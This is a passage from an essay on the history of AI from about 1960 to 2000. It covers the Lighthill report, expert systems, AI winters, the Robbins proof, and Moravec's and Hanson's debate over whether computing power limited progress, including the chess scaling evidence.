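The committee was right about the quality of translation in 1966, but the programs it condemned led to later ones. Hutchins believes one of the committee's four samples came from a forerunner of SYSTRAN, which the US Air Force adopted in 1970. In 1997 the search engine AltaVista used SYSTRAN to offer free translation on the web. The results were clumsy, but they let millions of people get the gist of a foreign page. In Montreal, the group Colmerauer had once led built a program that translated Canadian weather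 bulletins from 1977 onwards with little correction. Forecasts use few words and few kinds of sentence, so the program seldom had to choose between meanings such as "cell" and "cage".

### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council commissioned its own review because applications for AI funding were increasing. It chose an outsider, James Lighthill, a Cambridge professor of applied mathematics known for his work on fluid flow. He spent two months reading and consulting researchers. His survey opens the *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), which also prints other scientists' replies. McCarthy wrote in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill referred to many authors but to no specific papers. This is nearly true, but Lighthill did discuss Winograd's thesis on SHRDLU at length.

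Lighthill divided AI into three activities. Advanced automation meant replacing people at particular tasks. Computer-based research on the nervous system meant modelling how brains work. "Building robots" covered any program that mimicked a human ability without doing a useful job, including programs that played games or stacked imaginary blocks. He thought automation and brain modelling had some respectable results, though fewer than researchers had hoped. He thought robot-building, which would have joined them into a single science, was failing.

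His account of the field in 1972 is bleak. Printed letters had proved surprisingly difficult for computers to recognize, and handwriting seemed "completely out of reach". Programs that learned from new speakers could handle only tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits, and he called the large sums spent on recognizing ordinary speech "wholly wasted". Robots needed a great deal of computer time to tell simple objects apart against a plain background. Engineers were struggling to give them the hand-eye coordination that an octopus can learn.

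Lighthill blamed the combinatorial explosion, which he said AI researchers had failed to take seriously. He thought programs avoided it only when they contained a lot of human knowledge about a narrow subject. His example was DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds from mass spectrometer readings. AI's long-term goal, a general-purpose program, seemed to him "as remote as ever".

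Lighthill judged work on automation against what ordinary engineers had achieved in the same years. British engineers had used classical control methods to build an automatic landing system for aircraft, and regulators had approved it only after seeing evidence of a failure rate below one in ten million. An AI program that worked fairly well looked poor beside that. The comparison is reasonable for a council that wants useful machines, but it is of little use for judging research meant to produce understanding. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that the work Lighthill condemned was basic research with its own aim, which was to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour.

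An introduction to the online edition of the Lighthill report describes a "massive loss of confidence in AI" among British academics that lasted almost a decade. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government used the report as its basis for ending support for AI research at all but two universities. Funding returned in the 1980s with the Alvey Programme, part of Britain's response to Japan's Fifth Generation project.

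Lighthill also looked 25 years ahead, to 1997. He expected AI to advance fastest where researchers focused on one practical problem and learned its details, and he expected the field to split along those lines. Much of this came true. Speech and vision researchers, for example, later held their own large conferences. But he was much too pessimistic about programs that read and listen.

### Programs that read, listen and see

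In 1962, IBM demonstrated a machine that recognized 16 spoken words. In 1976, four years after Lighthill's verdict, Harpy, a program at Carnegie Mellon University, could handle sentences built from 1,011 words. By 1992 the same university had Sphinx II, which, according to Moravec, could handle any English speaker and a vocabulary of several thousand words. It ran on a workstation that carried out 15 million instructions per second (MIPS), with signal-processing circuits that added another 100 MIPS. It learned its word detectors from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers, instead of relying on detectors written by hand.

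A few years later anyone could buy dictation software for a personal computer. Casual conversation was much harder to transcribe, and around 2000 the best laboratory systems still got roughly one word in four or five wrong on recorded telephone calls. Dictation programs also couldn't answer even the simplest questions about the text they had typed.

Character reading followed a similar course. Good programs for reading most printed and typed text appeared at the end of the 1980s, when programmers still designed detectors for parts of letters by hand. Later programs learned unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the Post Office was using handwriting readers to sort mail.

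Computer vision went more slowly. In 1963 Lawrence Roberts at MIT wrote a program that worked out the shapes of plain blocks from a photograph, and in 1966 MIT's AI group assigned some students to build a significant part of a visual system over the summer. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon van called Navlab steered itself for 98% of a 2,800-mile drive across the United States while people worked the pedals. It could follow a road by finding lane markings and similar features, without recognizing objects such as dogs or pushchairs. No program in 2000 could list the contents of an ordinary holiday snapshot.

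Robots made the least progress towards human ability. Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s, moved among large blocks in specially prepared rooms. Muehlhauser quotes the historian Daniel Crevier as saying that it "could barely negotiate straight corridors". NASA's Sojourner drove about 100 metres on Mars in 1997. By 2000 factories had about 750,000 robots, but most repeated motions that engineers had specified, and picking one part out of a jumbled bin was still a research problem. Moravec reports that just finding the objects took about an hour on computers of about 10 MIPS.

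### Proofs, schedules and checkers

Lighthill had also written that in theorem proving, the combinatorial explosion was cancelling out the benefit of faster computers. The best-known result of the 1990s shows how far researchers could overcome this problem and how much human help they needed.

In 1933 the mathematician E. V. Huntington published three equations from which all of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "or" and "not", follows. Two of them state that the order and grouping of a sum make no difference. In the third, x + y stands for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x":

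```
n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x
```

His student Herbert Robbins conjectured that a simpler equation would do instead:

```
n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x
```

This is true in Boolean algebra. "Not (not P or not Q)" means "P and Q", so the left side means "(x or y) and (x or not y)", which is just x. The hard question is whether Huntington's equation follows from the simpler one. Neither man could settle it. The logician Alfred Tarski later gave the problem to many of his students, who couldn't solve it either.

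In the early 1980s, Steve Winker proved by hand that, to solve the Robbins problem, it would be enough to show that every algebra obeying Robbins's equation has two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C). William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory then set a program called EQP to work on this condition. EQP assumed that no such pair exists and combined equations in search of a contradiction. Because the order of a sum is irrelevant, two equations can combine in an enormous number of ways. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Robbins equation*, EQP kept only the simplest combinations, which sometimes cut millions of inferences to tens. Discarding the others could have eliminated every route to a proof.

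EQP found the proof on 10 October 1996. *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) reports that the successful search took about eight days on an IBM RS/6000 processor and used about 30 megabytes of memory. A second program, Otter, used EQP's result to construct a more detailed proof, and a very simple program then checked each step.

McCune wrote that finding the proof was not a matter of "giving the conjecture and pushing a button" (quoted in Mathesis Universalis, 1997). He watched the output, adjusted the settings and tried again, through fourteen searches and about five weeks of computing time. The result was a new theorem that good mathematicians had failed to prove for six decades. But people had chosen the problem, found Winker's condition and designed the shortcut, and the mathematicians who studied the proof gained little insight from it.

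Constraint solving drew less attention and was probably more useful. A constraint problem consists of variables, the values each can take, and rules that forbid some combinations. In a school timetable, the variables are lessons, the values are rooms and hours, and one rule is that no teacher can be in two rooms at once. Early programs tried values one at a time and backtracked when they got stuck. In the 1970s researchers developed ways to remove values that cannot work early, which leaves fewer choices at each step. When such a program colours one country on a map red, it removes red from each neighbour's list. If a neighbour then has only one colour left, the program assigns it.

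Around 1990 researchers tried starting with a complete but faulty schedule and repairing one clash at a time. This cut the time needed to schedule a week of observations on the Hubble Space Telescope from three weeks to about ten minutes. During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91 the American military used an AI planning program, DART, to organise the transport of up to 50,000 vehicles, people and loads of cargo at a time. DARPA, the Pentagon agency that had funded much of American AI, later claimed that this one application had repaid its thirty years of investment in the field. DARPA had an interest in saying so, but the claim would not have been plausible in 1973.

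In checkers, Samuel's learning program beat a state champion in 1962 but lost every game it played against two of the world's best players in 1966. Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta began work on Chinook in 1989. It searched many moves ahead, scored positions with a hand-tuned formula, and looked up the exact result once few enough pieces remained. In 1992 Chinook lost a title match to Marion Tinsley, the strongest player in the game's history, by four wins to two with 33 draws. Tinsley had lost only a handful of games in the previous forty years. The first six games of their 1994 rematch were drawn, and Tinsley then withdrew because of illness. Chinook took the world man-machine title and defended it the following year. It never beat Tinsley in a match, but by 2000 few people doubted that it was stronger than any living player.

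### How an expert system's rules work

Chinook's knowledge took the form of a scoring formula. An expert system stores what specialists know as separate rules, and the best-known example is MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. One of its rules, in plain words, is:

```
IF    the organism stains gram-negative
AND   it is rod-shaped
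AND   it grows without oxygen
THEN  it is a Bacteroides (certainty 0.6)
```

MYCIN works backwards from the conclusion to the conditions, much as Prolog does. If it lacks a fact, it searches for a rule that would supply it, or prompts the doctor for it. *Details of the Consultation System* gives another rule that has almost the same conditions but requires an organism that grows with oxygen, and points to a different class of bacteria.

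The number at the end is a certainty factor, which ranges from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). Suppose the doctor is sure of the stain and the shape but only 0.8 certain about the oxygen. MYCIN multiplies the lowest of the conditions' certainties, 0.8, by the rule's 0.6 to get 0.48. If a second rule supports the same conclusion at 0.5, MYCIN adds half of the remaining 0.52, for a total of 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74.

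In a 1979 test, eight specialists judged treatments for ten cases of meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. They rated 65% of the treatments proposed by the program MYCIN acceptable, against 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. But hospitals never used MYCIN routinely, and it could not handle problems its rules didn't cover. McCarthy pointed out that for cholera it would prescribe two weeks of antibiotics and nothing else, and the patient would die of dehydration before the antibiotics killed the bacteria.

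### The boom in expert systems and its collapse

The first big commercial success was R1, also called XCON. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon wrote it for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), whose own attempt at a conventional program had failed. Customers ordered VAX computers as lists of parts, and R1 worked out whether each list was complete and how the parts fitted together. At each stage its rules usually determined the next step, so it needed little search. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that R1 had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95 to 98% accuracy.

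Estimates of how much R1 saved DEC differ. Russell and Norvig, whom Muehlhauser quotes, put the figure at $40 million a year by 1986, while the page on R1's configuration work gives $25 million. Russell and Norvig also report that DEC had 40 expert systems by 1988 and that DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development, saving about $10 million a year. DuPont's savings averaged roughly $100,000 a year per system in use, which is worthwhile but suggests that R1 was exceptional. *The Rise of the Expert Company* (Feigenbaum 1988) collects examples from IBM, Toyota, American Express and others, but they are not a neutral sample because Feigenbaum had helped to found expert-system companies.

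Russell and Norvig report that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. By 1984, some researchers were uneasy. Muehlhauser traces the term "AI winter" to a panel that year, where Drew McDermott (not the McDermott who wrote R1) warned that expectations were too high and might end in disaster. Fortune magazine reported the same year that Minsky and Roger Schank, another senior researcher, thought expert systems rested largely on 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

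The market for expert systems began to collapse in 1987. Companies found that extracting rules from specialists was slow, that the specialists disagreed, and that each change in the business meant changing the rules. Even R1 needed expensive rewriting. Many systems also depended on costly Lisp machines. A new head of computing research at DARPA sharply cut AI funding. Over the next few years, hundreds of AI companies closed, merged or changed their business.

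After the collapse, programs using the same kind of rules kept approving loans and checking orders in the 1990s, usually as parts of larger software that nobody advertised as AI. Investors had paid for a general method of capturing expertise, but the method worked well only for narrow, stable tasks that somebody could write down.

### When was the first AI winter?

Historians mostly agree about the slump of the late 1980s, but they date the first one differently because they emphasize different events. Those who start it around 1973 cite the Lighthill report and a fall in DARPA's funding. Russell and Norvig start with the ALPAC report and add the decline in support for neural networks after 1969. Nilsson acknowledges the damage from the Lighthill report and an American law that steered military money away from basic research, but he counts the decade after 1975 as a boom because the promise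 of applications kept overall funding up.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different researchers. A translation specialist in Washington lost her grant in 1966, and a roboticist in Edinburgh lost his after 1973, but a Stanford researcher building expert systems barely experienced an AI winter before 1987. The "forty years of effort" was therefore never one continuous effort on any one problem. During about half of the period, for example, the US government provided little money for machine translation.

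### Did people stop counting solved problems as AI?

Researchers often complain that people stop calling a task AI as soon as a computer can do it. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Larry Tesler said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. If he was right, progress looks slow partly because people stop counting the successes as AI.

There is evidence that people discounted what AI programs achieved. The 1984 Fortune article said that expert systems had no more claim to "intelligence" than many conventional programs. Lighthill attributed the modest strength of chess programs to the people who wrote their scoring formulas, and credited the computer only with speed and reliability. By 2000 few people thought of a mail sorter or an algebra program as AI. Researchers contributed to this, since after 1987 many of them avoided the label to get grants and jobs.

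But people also had a good reason to change their minds. Researchers in the 1950s worked on games and proofs because they expected the methods to carry over to other kinds of thinking. Chinook could beat almost anyone at checkers but could not have played noughts and crosses, so it is reasonable to conclude that checkers was a poorer test of intelligence than it had seemed. Some work also kept the AI label, since people went on calling translation, speech and robotics AI throughout. The complaint is therefore true of many useful programs, though not all, and leaving those programs out underrates what the field produced. Including them adds to the third column of the table without removing anything from the fourth.

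### Slow by which measure?

AI progressed more slowly than its founders expected in every field in the table, though some fields still advanced a long way from where they started. Speech recognition went from 16 words to tens of thousands, and checkers programs overtook nearly every human player. Translation of unrestricted text improved much less, and robots in 2000 were still far from matching a child's skill with unfamiliar objects. Judged by its usefulness, the test that Lighthill and ALPAC both applied, AI did badly until about 1980 and respectably afterwards.

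The premise of slow progress holds up best on generality, the measure that matters most for the argument. Engineers could connect a speech recognizer to a translator, as a German project called Verbmobil did in the 1990s for conversations about appointments and travel. But progress in one row of the table helped little in most others, and no program could learn a new job from a short explanation, as an office trainee does. If human-level AI requires that ability, researchers could demonstrate very little of it after forty years.

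Even so, "slow" describes the average pace over the period better than the pace in any one decade. In 1972, after more than ten years of research, machines still struggled to read print. Within another 25 years, they were reading handwritten addresses for the Post Office. Projecting the early pace forward would not have predicted this, and Lighthill, who reviewed the field with some care, did not foresee it.

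## Did a shortage of computing power hold the field back?

Researchers got much faster computers in the years when machines learned to read handwriting, and Moravec thought this explained the progress. He claimed in a 1998 paper that AI programs tend to improve at the pace at which researchers get access to faster hardware. That would mean the field stalls whenever its hardware does, which he thought had happened for thirty years. If he was right, the slow decades mostly show what people could do with slow computers.

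### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec estimated that computing power in general grew a hundred thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed close to 1 MIPS. AI laboratories took almost all of the improvement in the form of lower prices. These are his figures:

| Period | Typical machine in an AI laboratory | Speed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | A good fraction of 1 MIPS | Comparable to a 1998 supercomputer (tens of millions of dollars) |
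| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A good fraction of 1 MIPS | A few million dollars |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | Just under 1 MIPS | Not given |
| Early 1980s | VAX | 1 MIPS | $100,000 |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | About 1 MIPS | $10,000 |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | 1 MIPS | $1,000 |
| 1994 | Not given | 30 MIPS | Not given |
| 1998 | Not given | 500 MIPS | Not given |

The few AI centres of the 1950s had the largest computers of the day. Their early programs disappointed, but the American government kept paying for medium-sized machines, partly because Sputnik had made it wary of technological surprises. Military support fell sharply around 1970, and the laboratories used ageing PDP-10 computers for the rest of the decade. The manufacturer gave Stanford a slightly faster one, which ran at 1.5 MIPS. Funding recovered somewhat in the 1980s, but more groups now shared it, and researchers were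 glad to have their own small computers instead of waiting for time on a large one.

By 1990 a 1-MIPS machine cost $1,000, and nobody had much reason to buy anything cheaper. After that, improvements in chips went into speed rather than lower prices, and the power available to each program doubled every year. A later version of Moravec's chart, *AI's Sudden Boil*, shows that power at 1,000 MIPS in 2000.

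Moravec used computer vision to show what faster computers made possible. At 1 MIPS, a program can follow a white line in live video. At 10 MIPS it can follow a complex grey patch, as early self-driving vans did, and at 100 MIPS it can follow an ordinary road. The proof of the Robbins conjecture is another example. Moravec rated McCune's processor at 50 MIPS, and at 1 MIPS the five-week search for the proof would have taken nearly five years.

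Slow computers may also have favoured hand-written programs over machine learning. Moravec observed that at 1 MIPS the best results came from code that programmers had trimmed by hand to do as little computation as possible. Programs at 100 MIPS weighed many hypotheses and had too many parameters to set by hand, so learning worked better.

These figures are one participant's estimates of a typical machine, and MIPS is a crude unit. Anders Sandberg, commenting on the paper, objected that the measure depends heavily on the test program and the design of the computer. Moravec replied that the standard tests usually agreed to within a factor of two. An error of that size hardly matters beside a factor of a hundred thousand. It is much less certain that the missing speed held the programs back.

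### Chess kept the fastest machines

Chess comes closest to a controlled comparison because it escaped the freeze in computing power. Computer makers valued the publicity, so they lent chess programmers their best machines, including Control Data and Cray supercomputers being tested before delivery to nuclear weapons laboratories. If computing power limited progress, chess should have advanced while the rest of AI stalled.

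Chess also has a good measure of progress, the Elo rating, which is calculated from game results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them. Beginners rate around 800, and Garry Kasparov, the world champion in the 1990s, reached about 2,850. *Agony to ecstasy* (Moravec, 1998) charts the best programs' rise from about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997.

In 1958 Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 played full games but, in Moravec's word, "atrociously". MacHack, the first program to enter a tournament, drew one game and lost four against an amateur in 1967. The next year David Levy, an International Master, bet McCarthy and Newell that no computer would beat him within ten years. According to *Chess and Informatics*, he won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7 by 4½ to 1½, but lost one game, the first a computer had won against a master. Chess 4.7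 came from Northwestern University, whose programs ran on Control Data machines.

Around the same time, Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories built Belle, a computer whose circuits were laid out like a chessboard and could find every legal move in one step. In 1985 Carnegie Mellon's HiTech, which also had special hardware, examined 175,000 positions a second and earned a master's rating, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Knows the Right Moves, Is Master at Game of Chess*. Deep Blue, which IBM developed from a line of student-designed machines, examined 100 million positions a second in 1996. It won its first game against Kasparov that year but lost the match 4–2. In May 1997 an improved version examined 200 million positions a second and beat him 3½–2½.

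Moravec converted Deep Blue's speed into millions of instructions per second (MIPS). An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine one chess position, so Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second were equivalent to about 3 million MIPS. Without its chess chips, Deep Blue had only about a thousand MIPS. By the same conversion, HiTech was equivalent to about 2,800 MIPS in 1985, when most AI researchers were using 1-MIPS computers.

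Moravec's history of computer chess therefore fits his claim. Chess programs had thousands of times the usual computing power, and they reached the level of the best human players while other fields struggled. But this still took forty years, and a faster machine can play better chess simply by looking further ahead. Chess may be a poor guide to problems where speed has no such obvious use.

### Whose computer sets the pace?

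Robin Hanson raised this difficulty and one other in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (March 1998). He said that the article had made him consider becoming much more hopeful about AI, but that Moravec had not anticipated obvious objections.

Hanson asked whether progress depended on the median researcher's computer or on the largest computer any researcher had. If it was the median, a government could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest, and he doubted that Moravec would endorse this. If it was the largest, Moravec had to show that nobody outside a few exceptional fields had more than 1 MIPS before 1990. Hanson thought some AI researchers had used the Connection Machine, a large parallel computer, by then.

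Moravec answered that money was the main constraint, since the few million dollars the field had spent on computers over decades would not have bought a serious supercomputer. McCarthy and others had also taught generations of students that they did not need one.

Moravec had used the Connection Machine, whose maker, Thinking Machines, gave several models with 4,096 processors to AI laboratories. The processors sat in a grid and were slow to exchange data. On a sabbatical at the company in 1992, Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running a program that combined a robot's sensor readings into a map. The program had to keep lining up two separate grids, and the delays held it to about 40 MIPS. His desktop workstation ran at 20 MIPS, so two of them would have done the job more cheaply. He said that others had the same experience and that the donated machines were used very little. His experience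 counters Hanson's point about the largest computer only for problems that do not fit a grid, and it dates from after the freeze.

Moravec conceded part of the point about the median. Giving 1% of AI sites the equipment of the other 99% would have increased each remaining site's computing power a hundredfold, equal to about seven years of hardware progress, but he expected the political reaction to cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that the remaining researchers would still be better off, since a tenth of the money spread over a hundredth of the researchers leaves each with ten times as much. Moravec then agreed that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers got an enormous amount of computing power overnight, but held that computing power was the limit "under current circumstances".

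Hanson also objected that the examples came from a selected group of fields. Progress had followed computer speed in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. He said many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought the work needed too much computing. They chose problems they believed were limited by how much a program knew, and they attributed slow progress to the amount of knowledge still to be encoded. Success in the fields they avoided is therefore poor evidence that computer speed was holding back work on the problems they chose.

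Moravec replied that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reach full intelligence by copying only the conscious surface of thought. He said most human competence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether people would collect that knowledge fast enough to keep pace with hardware. Moravec never answered directly, saying only that perfecting larger systems would take much more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted, and that he hoped a commercial robot industry would pay for it.

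Another commentator in the same exchange, Wlodzislaw Duch, pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project, whose planners had also emphasized speed and got little from it. Moravec answered that a mouse's brain is about a thousandth the size of a person's, and nobody expects a mouse to reason like a person. He estimated that computers had a hundred millionth of the power needed. This explains why a fast logic machine could still fall far short, but it makes the theory hard to test, since almost any failure before the 2020s would fit it.

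### A thousand researchers or ten

In a later reply, Moravec gave a simple model of his view. He assumed that a researcher costs $100,000 a year, as does a workstation with support, and that the workstation runs at 100 million instructions per second (MIPS) in year 1. He also assumed that the price of computing halves every year and that human-level AI requires 100 million MIPS, his estimate for the human brain. A researcher with more money can buy a proportionally faster machine.

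With 1,000 researchers at one workstation each, the programme costs $200 million a year. The machines need to become a million times as fast, which takes about twenty doublings at one a year, so AI arrives in year 20. Moravec then imagined firing some of the researchers and giving the rest faster machines. The last column of the table below multiplies the number of researchers by the number of years.

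| Researchers | Computing power each, in workstations | Year the hardware suffices | Researcher-years of work by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 | 140 |

Firing 99% of the field would bring the hardware forward by only six years, because prices fall so quickly that spending a hundred times more per person saves less than seven years of waiting. Each of the ten remaining researchers would also have to do the work of about 143 people in the original plan. Moravec did not believe that they could. He saw AI research as a repetition of evolution by trial and error, in which many contributions depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

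The total amount of computing is the same in every row, equal to 1,000 workstations. In the model, AI arrives sooner only if that power is concentrated in fewer machines, because the model assumes that AI becomes possible once a single researcher's computer is fast enough. Hanson had been asking for a defence of that assumption. He concluded that Moravec had the start of a model but had left out how many trials success would take, what each would cost, and how the number of trials depended on the number of researchers. He wanted a production function, which in economics is a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs.

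A simple version, for illustration, would be:

```
discoveries per year = A × L^a × M^b
```

Suppose research output equals A × L^a × M^b, where L is the number of researchers, M is the computing power each one has, A is a constant, and a and b measure how much L and M matter. Firing half the researchers and doubling the computing power of the rest multiplies output by 2^(b − a), so it raises output only if b is larger than a. If b is close to zero, M hardly mattered, and keeping it constant for thirty years did little harm. If b is large, the field wasted much of its effort in those years.

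Hanson concluded that if researchers did not get in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. In 1998 nobody knew the values of a and b for AI.

### How much did better algorithms contribute?

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected ratings and speeds for chess programs from 1957 to 2019. They found that a program with ten times the computing power was rated 242 points higher on average, and that computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. The Deep Blue team counted on about 200 points for each tenfold increase when they planned their hardware. Moravec estimated that search speed rose ten millionfold over forty years, which is seven tenfold increases. At 200 points each, speed would account for 1,400 of the roughly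 1,900 points that chess programs gained.

The 88% figure probably overstates hardware's contribution. Computers and algorithms improved over the same sixty years, so a statistical fit cannot easily separate their effects. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure for computing power implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use it. They defend the claim that more computing power causes better results with evidence from engineers, who routinely improve results by running the same program for longer.

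Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, measured the effect of search depth in the 1970s by playing versions of the machine that searched to different depths against each other. Each extra level of search added about 200 rating points for versions rated between 1,400 and 2,000, and less for stronger ones. A program needs to be about six times faster to search one level deeper. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) used this and other evidence to estimate how much of the improvement in chess programs came from hardware. The programs had improved by about 50 points a year over four decades, and Grace's noisy data were consistent with hardware causing about half of that. She rejected a claim that every extra level between 1978 and 1989 had been worth 200 points, because it would mean that chess software had made almost no progress in those eleven years.

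Grace found a similar balance in the six areas she studied, including factoring large numbers and simulating physics, where the gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as the gains from hardware. Some programs for scheduling and similar optimization problems roughly doubled in speed every year on the same computers. She warned that people tend to report on the algorithms that improve fastest, and that qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than those people care about more.

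A direct way to separate the two causes is to run a modern program on an old computer. Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) simulated this with Stockfish 8, a leading chess program of the 2010s, by limiting the number of positions it could examine to match the speeds of old machines. Stockfish still played at Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS, about the speed of a good personal computer from 1994.

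He revised the experiment a year later, with settings that others could repeat. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Stockfish reached Kasparov's level on a personal computer from about 1997, whereas the programs people actually had on personal computers reached it only around 2006, a difference of roughly ten years of progress in software. When Stockfish searched the full 17.5 million positions per move, halving the computing power lowered its rating by 14 points. At a few thousand positions per move, the last halving he tested lowered it by 335.

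Deep Blue examined some 36 billion positions per move, at about three minutes a move, while Stockfish 8 needed around 100,000 to play at a similar level. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, had expected faster hardware to close the gap. In *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (1999), he thought that a new chip could search 30 million positions a second, against 2 to 2.5 million for each chip in 1997, and might let a desktop computer beat the champion. But most of the improvement eventually came from better choices about which positions to examine.

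Chess programmers could not have beaten Kasparov years earlier just by being cleverer. Computers of the 1990s could have run Stockfish, but they were too slow for the testing needed to develop it. Programmers improve Stockfish by playing thousands of fast games after each change to see whether the new version wins more often. By Hippke's figures, a good computer of 2021 examined about 11,500 times as many positions a second as a typical one of 1995, so a test game that takes a minute today would have taken about eight days in 1995.

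Following a suggestion by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Hippke also ran the test in the other direction, giving an old program new hardware. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. Good personal computers became about eight times as fast over that period, but the old version needed 32 times the computing power to match the new one. Eight times the power closed 30 to 50% of the gap, depending on how he measured it, so algorithms account for the other 50 to 70%. The games lasted 30 seconds or less, and the balance may differ in slower play. Hippke also tested Rebel, one of the strongest programs of the 1990s, and it lost all thousand games against a modern Stockfish.

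The estimates of hardware's share run from under a third to nearly nine tenths, partly because they cover different periods. Early programs searched so few positions that faster hardware helped a great deal, while recent ones search so many that better evaluation of them helps more. The thirty years Moravec discussed fall in the early period, where his explanation is strongest.

Go, a board game with many more possible moves than chess, gives him less support. Thompson and colleagues found almost the same average gain, 246 points for ten times the computing power, but computing power accounted for only 49% of the variation. Go programs were still weak when Deep Blue won in 1997, and a new search method improved them sharply in 2006. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined that method with learned judgement of positions. It also used very roughly 7,500 times the computing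 power of Deep Blue, so it relied on both computers and ideas that Go programmers lacked in 1997.

### What the freeze does to the argument from slow progress

If computer speed limited AI even partly, the record from 1960 to 1990 shows what AI could do on 1-MIPS machines, and it predicts later progress only if computing power stays at that level. Moravec's target was 100 million MIPS, eight tenfold increases above 1 MIPS. The computing power available to the typical AI program made none of those increases in thirty years and about a third of them in the next eight. A critic who averaged the whole period would have seriously underestimated how fast hardware was improving at the time of the forecast. These figures measure progress in computers, and they show progress in AI only if Moravec was right that AI advances with computing power.

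The argument from elapsed years is weakened more, because thirty years of attempts on equally slow machines look more like one attempt repeated. If 1 MIPS could never have been enough, those failures were certain in advance and are no evidence about the chance of success at a million MIPS. But nobody knew how much computing power was needed, and anyone who thought, as McCarthy more or less did, that a good enough program might run on a PDP-10 should have become less confident of that with each year that passed.

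Chess shows that slow progress can be a good guide to when a breakthrough will come if its input grows steadily and people can measure the distance left. The best programs went from about 800 points in 1956 to about 2,000 in 1980, or 50 points a year. At that rate, they would have reached Kasparov's 2,850 in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat him. A forecaster in 1980 could have made this calculation, but would have had to guess that companies would keep paying for larger machines. The forecaster could not have done the same for translation or common sense, which had no rating scale and whose researchers were not being lent supercomputers.

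Each equal gain in chess rating required multiplying computing power, so steady progress depended on exponential growth in computing power. Thompson and colleagues expect improvement to slow in many fields if chips stop getting cheaper at the old pace. Growth in computing power can therefore explain why progress sped up after 1990, but it doesn't guarantee that progress will stay fast.

A shortage of computing power explains least about the lack of generality, the field's largest shortfall in 2000, because faster computers made each program better only at the task its programmers had chosen. Hanson suspected that the remaining fields were short of knowledge, or of a way to acquire it, and nothing Moravec said in reply refuted this.

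## Was the field missing knowledge, or using the wrong methods?

Hanson suspected that the fields that faster computers did not help were short of knowledge. Edward Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat thought the remedy was to write the missing knowledge down, and Lenat spent almost forty years trying. The rival explanation is that symbolic AI was the wrong method, because much of what people know never takes the form of rules. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued this from 1965, and neural network researchers were looking for a method that did without rules.

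### The knowledge principle

In the late 1950s Newell, Shaw and Simon hoped to find methods of reasoning that would work on almost any problem. Feigenbaum, who had been Simon's student, drew a different lesson from DENDRAL, his program for identifying chemical compounds. Its method of reasoning was simple, and the program improved mainly when chemists gave it more rules about how molecules break apart. In 1977 he wrote that a program's skill comes mostly from the specialist knowledge in it and only secondarily from its way of drawing inferences. He and Lenat later called this the knowledge principle.

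The combinatorial explosion is one reason to believe the field was missing knowledge, because knowing which options to discard shortens a long search far more than a faster computer does.

Expert systems applied the principle but also exposed a gap in it. Mitchell attributes their brittleness to a lack of common sense, the subconscious knowledge that specialists rely on but never mention to the person writing the rules. Feigenbaum and Lenat argued that to avoid this brittleness, a program needs general knowledge to fall back on when its specialist rules don't cover a case.

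Lenat's 1976 doctoral project was a program called AM, which started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It found the prime numbers, and then it stopped making discoveries. Lenat concluded that it had used up the knowledge he had given it.

### Cyc

In 1984 Lenat started Cyc at MCC, a research consortium that American companies had set up in Texas to meet Japanese competition. The name comes from "encyclopedia", but his staff mostly wrote down what an encyclopedia leaves out because every reader knows it. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives as examples that people eat only while they are awake, that another person's nose is normally visible but their heart is not, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table.

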